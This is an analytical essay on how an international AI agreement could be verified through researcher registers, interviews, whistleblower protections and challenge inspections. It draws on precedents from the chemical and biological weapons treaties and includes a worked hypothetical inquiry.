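No country has ever demanded such an inspection, even though governments have repeatedly accused each other of violations. A government that demanded one might have to reveal how it knew where to look, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand in return. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a government determined to hide something.

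Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on those in the chemical treaty, but theirs would be easier to block. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 inspections a year, but the draft agreement's Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, the two likeliest suspects. Either could veto an inspection on its own soil without help, whereas a suspect under the chemical treaty needs many allies to block one.

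The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information the joint technical body collects, so that each can judge for itself. That would help an analyst decide whether to be suspicious, but it would not give inspectors access to a locked building.

### The biological weapons treaty's annual forms

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. In the late 1980s, its members agreed to exchange annual forms meant to build confidence, and several of the questions cover the same kinds of evidence that an observer of AI research would look for. One form covers the publication of biological research. Another covers each biological defense laboratory's staff numbers, scientific disciplines, publication policy and papers from the past year. Members dropped a form on scientific contact, which covered conferences and exchanges, in 2011.

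A laboratory that fills in such a form every year creates a baseline for comparing later years. If its staff doubles while its list of papers shrinks, other countries can ask why. However, members have no legal duty to return the forms, and for most of the system's history fewer than half did. No international body checks the answers.

The Soviet Union returned forms while it was running the largest biological weapons program in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. The West learned how large the program was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. When American and British experts visited several of the institutes in January 1991, their hosts had prepared cover stories. But at Koltsovo in Siberia, an employee told the British inspector David Kelly that the laboratory had been working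 with smallpox, and Soviet officials then tried to explain the statement away.

In that case, one insider's report and one unguarded answer revealed more than several years of forms. The visitors knew what to ask because Pasechnik had already told the British where to look. Without prior information, interviewers might have accepted the cover stories.

Forms could still be useful at the start of an AI agreement, before countries are ready for interviews. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching a full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. A country might declare how many technical staff each large AI developer employs and what it allows them to publish. This would reveal little beyond what rivals already try to find out.

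### An invented inquiry

Suppose an agreement like Scher and colleagues' draft has been in force for two years, and one country has registered 3,000 former frontier researchers. Inspectors visit each one twice a year. According to the register, one woman who used to train large models at a start-up now works on medical imaging at a hospital. When an inspector visits, the hospital says she left seven weeks ago. Two of her colleagues from the start-up have also left their registered workplaces.

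The inspectors had put the chance of a covert project involving this group at 2 percent. They think three such absences are three times as likely if there is a project as if there isn't, so they raise their estimate to about 6 percent.

Another member state asks for an explanation. Under the draft, the country has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer, half the time the chemical treaty allows. It replies that the three people are improving forecasts at a national weather institute, which is permitted work, and that the institute forgot to update the register. Baker and colleagues recommend following an unclear answer with a focused investigation that uses methods too expensive to apply to everyone. The inspectors therefore check the institute's payroll and find that it hired the three in the right week.

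They also ask for interviews. Three interviewers question the researchers separately at the same time so that the researchers can't compare answers. Each interviewer asks where the researcher works, who supervises them and what computers they use. Two researchers describe the institute's headquarters. The third describes a building that the institute has not mentioned, beside a disused airfield 40 kilometers away.

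People make mistakes in interviews, and one of the three may have visited another office. The inspectors judge the contradiction four times as likely with a covert project as without one. That raises their estimate of the chance of a covert project to about 20 percent, which is enough for the other member state to request an inspection.

If the Executive Council agrees, the host has 24 hours to open the building. Meanwhile, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. That might stop someone from driving away with a rack of chips, but staff inside could still delete their files. Scher suggests international search warrants that cover files and computers as well as buildings. A judge the host country has accepted in advance would approve them. Researchers usually keep notes on their experiments, so a thorough search may find traces even after a hurried cleanup.

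In this case the inspectors find 24 chips, each about as powerful as an H100, running a weather model. The draft agreement allows no more than 16 outside monitored sites. The institute had broken the agreement and hidden the building to avoid losing its chips, but it had done no banned research. If a banned project would have left some trace in the building 80 percent of the time, the search lowers the inspectors' estimate of the chance of such a project from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

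If the country had a seat on the council and had vetoed the inspection, the estimate would have stayed near 20 percent. It might have risen a little, since a veto is suspicious, but a government could also veto an inspection to protect an unrelated military secret.

The inspectors could take only a few cases as far as an inspection. If each round of visits left the jobs of 5 percent of the 3,000 registered researchers unconfirmed, they would have 150 people to ask about and at most 20 inspections a year. They would have to settle almost all of these cases through requests for clarification and interviews.

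### Measures that need the inspected state's cooperation

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that a country can use alone, such as whistleblowers, from those that need the suspected country's permission, such as interviews at AI developers.

The division is less clear for whistleblowers. Pasechnik reached the British without Soviet permission, and any country can offer rewards and asylum. But Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state could physically or digitally stop employees from contacting anyone. To address this, they propose regular in-person interviews, which require the state's consent.

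| Measure | What a country can do alone | What the inspected state's cooperation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading papers, patents and job advertisements | Nearly all of it | Staff lists and publication policies |
| National intelligence | Most of it | A promise not to conceal or interfere |
| Whistleblowing | Receive people who manage to make contact | Regular meetings, legal protection and safe travel |
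| Employment checks | Piece together public records and informants' reports | Payroll records and visits to workplaces |
| Interviews | Question people who are already abroad | Access to current staff |
| Auditors, monitoring software and signed statements | Nothing | The whole measure |
| Site inspections | Watch from outside | Entry |

Countries without large intelligence services would depend on others for much of what the first column lists. Baker and colleagues suggest that these countries might trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, since each would want to catch the other. That reasoning fails if the two powers agree to overlook each other's violations.

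A state's withdrawal of cooperation is also evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make obstruction itself a violation, or treat it as a sign of a more serious one, as nuclear inspectors do. This would discourage governments from stalling, but an inspector who infers a violation from obstruction can be badly wrong.

Iraq is the clearest warning against reading too much into scientists' refusal to be interviewed in private. In late 2002 the UN Security Council authorized inspectors to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families out of the country. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that the scientists his team had asked to interview would talk only at a government office or with an Iraqi official present. Some later agreed to private interviews. After the invasion that March, American-led search teams found no stockpiles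 of banned weapons and no active nuclear weapons program. The scientists had reason to fear their government whether or not it was hiding weapons, so their refusal was much weaker evidence of a hidden program than many people supposed.

### Surveillance of scientists

The most basic objection to all four proposals is that governments would keep lists of scientists who have done nothing wrong, follow their careers and question them about their work. A state could use such a list to punish critics or to stop valuable people from leaving. Scher acknowledges that governments could use these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and considers whistleblower programs among the least invasive.

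Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the alternative is worse. They expect that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. To limit abuse of the tracking, they suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and public disclosure of how governments use it.

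Their reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is both possible and close enough to justify the burden. It also compares outcomes for the world as a whole, so it doesn't address the harm to a researcher who loses a job because of a mistake in a register. Investigators in the China Initiative made many such mistakes with similar evidence. An agreement would need a way for people to see and correct their own entries and get their names removed, but the draft's articles on tracking and interviews do not provide one.

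The list could also grow. If "neighboring fields" came to include everyone who attends a leading AI conference, inspectors would follow about 70,000 people instead of a few thousand. Under the draft, the joint technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research, subject to a veto by the Executive Council, so researchers might come under surveillance without changing what they work on.

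Limits on publication raise a separate legal problem in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether the government can treat privately created information as secret from the moment it exists. A ban on publishing AI methods would raise the same question about a much larger field.

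Scher suggests that the problem may shrink as AI systems do more of the research, because people have fewer moral and legal objections to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of humans. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse illegal work and report it. A violator could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it.

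### Coached answers, reprisals and closed borders

A government running a covert program would coach its staff for interviews, but Baker and colleagues argue that people may still find it hard to lie convincingly, especially if interviewers can compare many accounts. They would protect legitimate secrets by restricting interviews to a narrow set of questions agreed in advance. This makes coaching easier because staff need to memorize only a few answers. Interviewers could reduce the problem by agreeing on the topics but not the wording, and by asking about ordinary details such as the journey to work.

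Deciding who else may attend an interview involves a similar conflict. Scher and Thiergart want interviews held in private at a neutral location. Scher and colleagues would let the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher from a foreign interrogator but not from the home state. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. That might ease fears of espionage, but it does not settle whether a government official may listen.

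Better lie detectors could still flag far more honest researchers than liars. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of liars and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people. If inspectors test 5,000 researchers, 50 of whom work for a covert program, the test will flag 40 of those 50 along with 495 innocent people. Scher would fund research on lie detection as an extra layer of screening. He notes, however, that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for this purpose, even though the CIA requires them for all its staff. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better lie detectors because governments could easily abuse them.

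Whistleblowers face the greatest personal danger. The draft agreement forbids governments and employers from dismissing, threatening, prosecuting or imprisoning them, cancels any confidentiality contract that would silence them, and extends the same protection to relatives and close associates. Members would also have to offer them asylum and travel documents. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear treaties contain no comparable protection against an informant's own government.

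The four proposals differ on whether to pay whistleblowers. Scher models rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see such rewards as payment for betraying one's country. An AI agreement would need another source of money for rewards, because a state caught running a secret program is unlikely to pay a fine.

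All these protections depend partly on the government that the whistleblower accuses. A promise of asylum abroad does little for someone who cannot leave, and China reportedly already requires some AI researchers and their families to get permission for foreign trips. The draft forbids countries from restricting a whistleblower's movements in retaliation, but a travel rule that applied to the whole profession before anyone spoke up might not count as retaliation.

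When borders are closed, regular meetings inside the country are the most practical option. If every registered researcher sees an inspector twice a year, a whistleblower does not attract attention by attending, and inspectors notice when someone stops coming. The arrangement covers only people on the register, so it would leave out a recent graduate whom a covert program hired straight from university, or an electrician at its data center.
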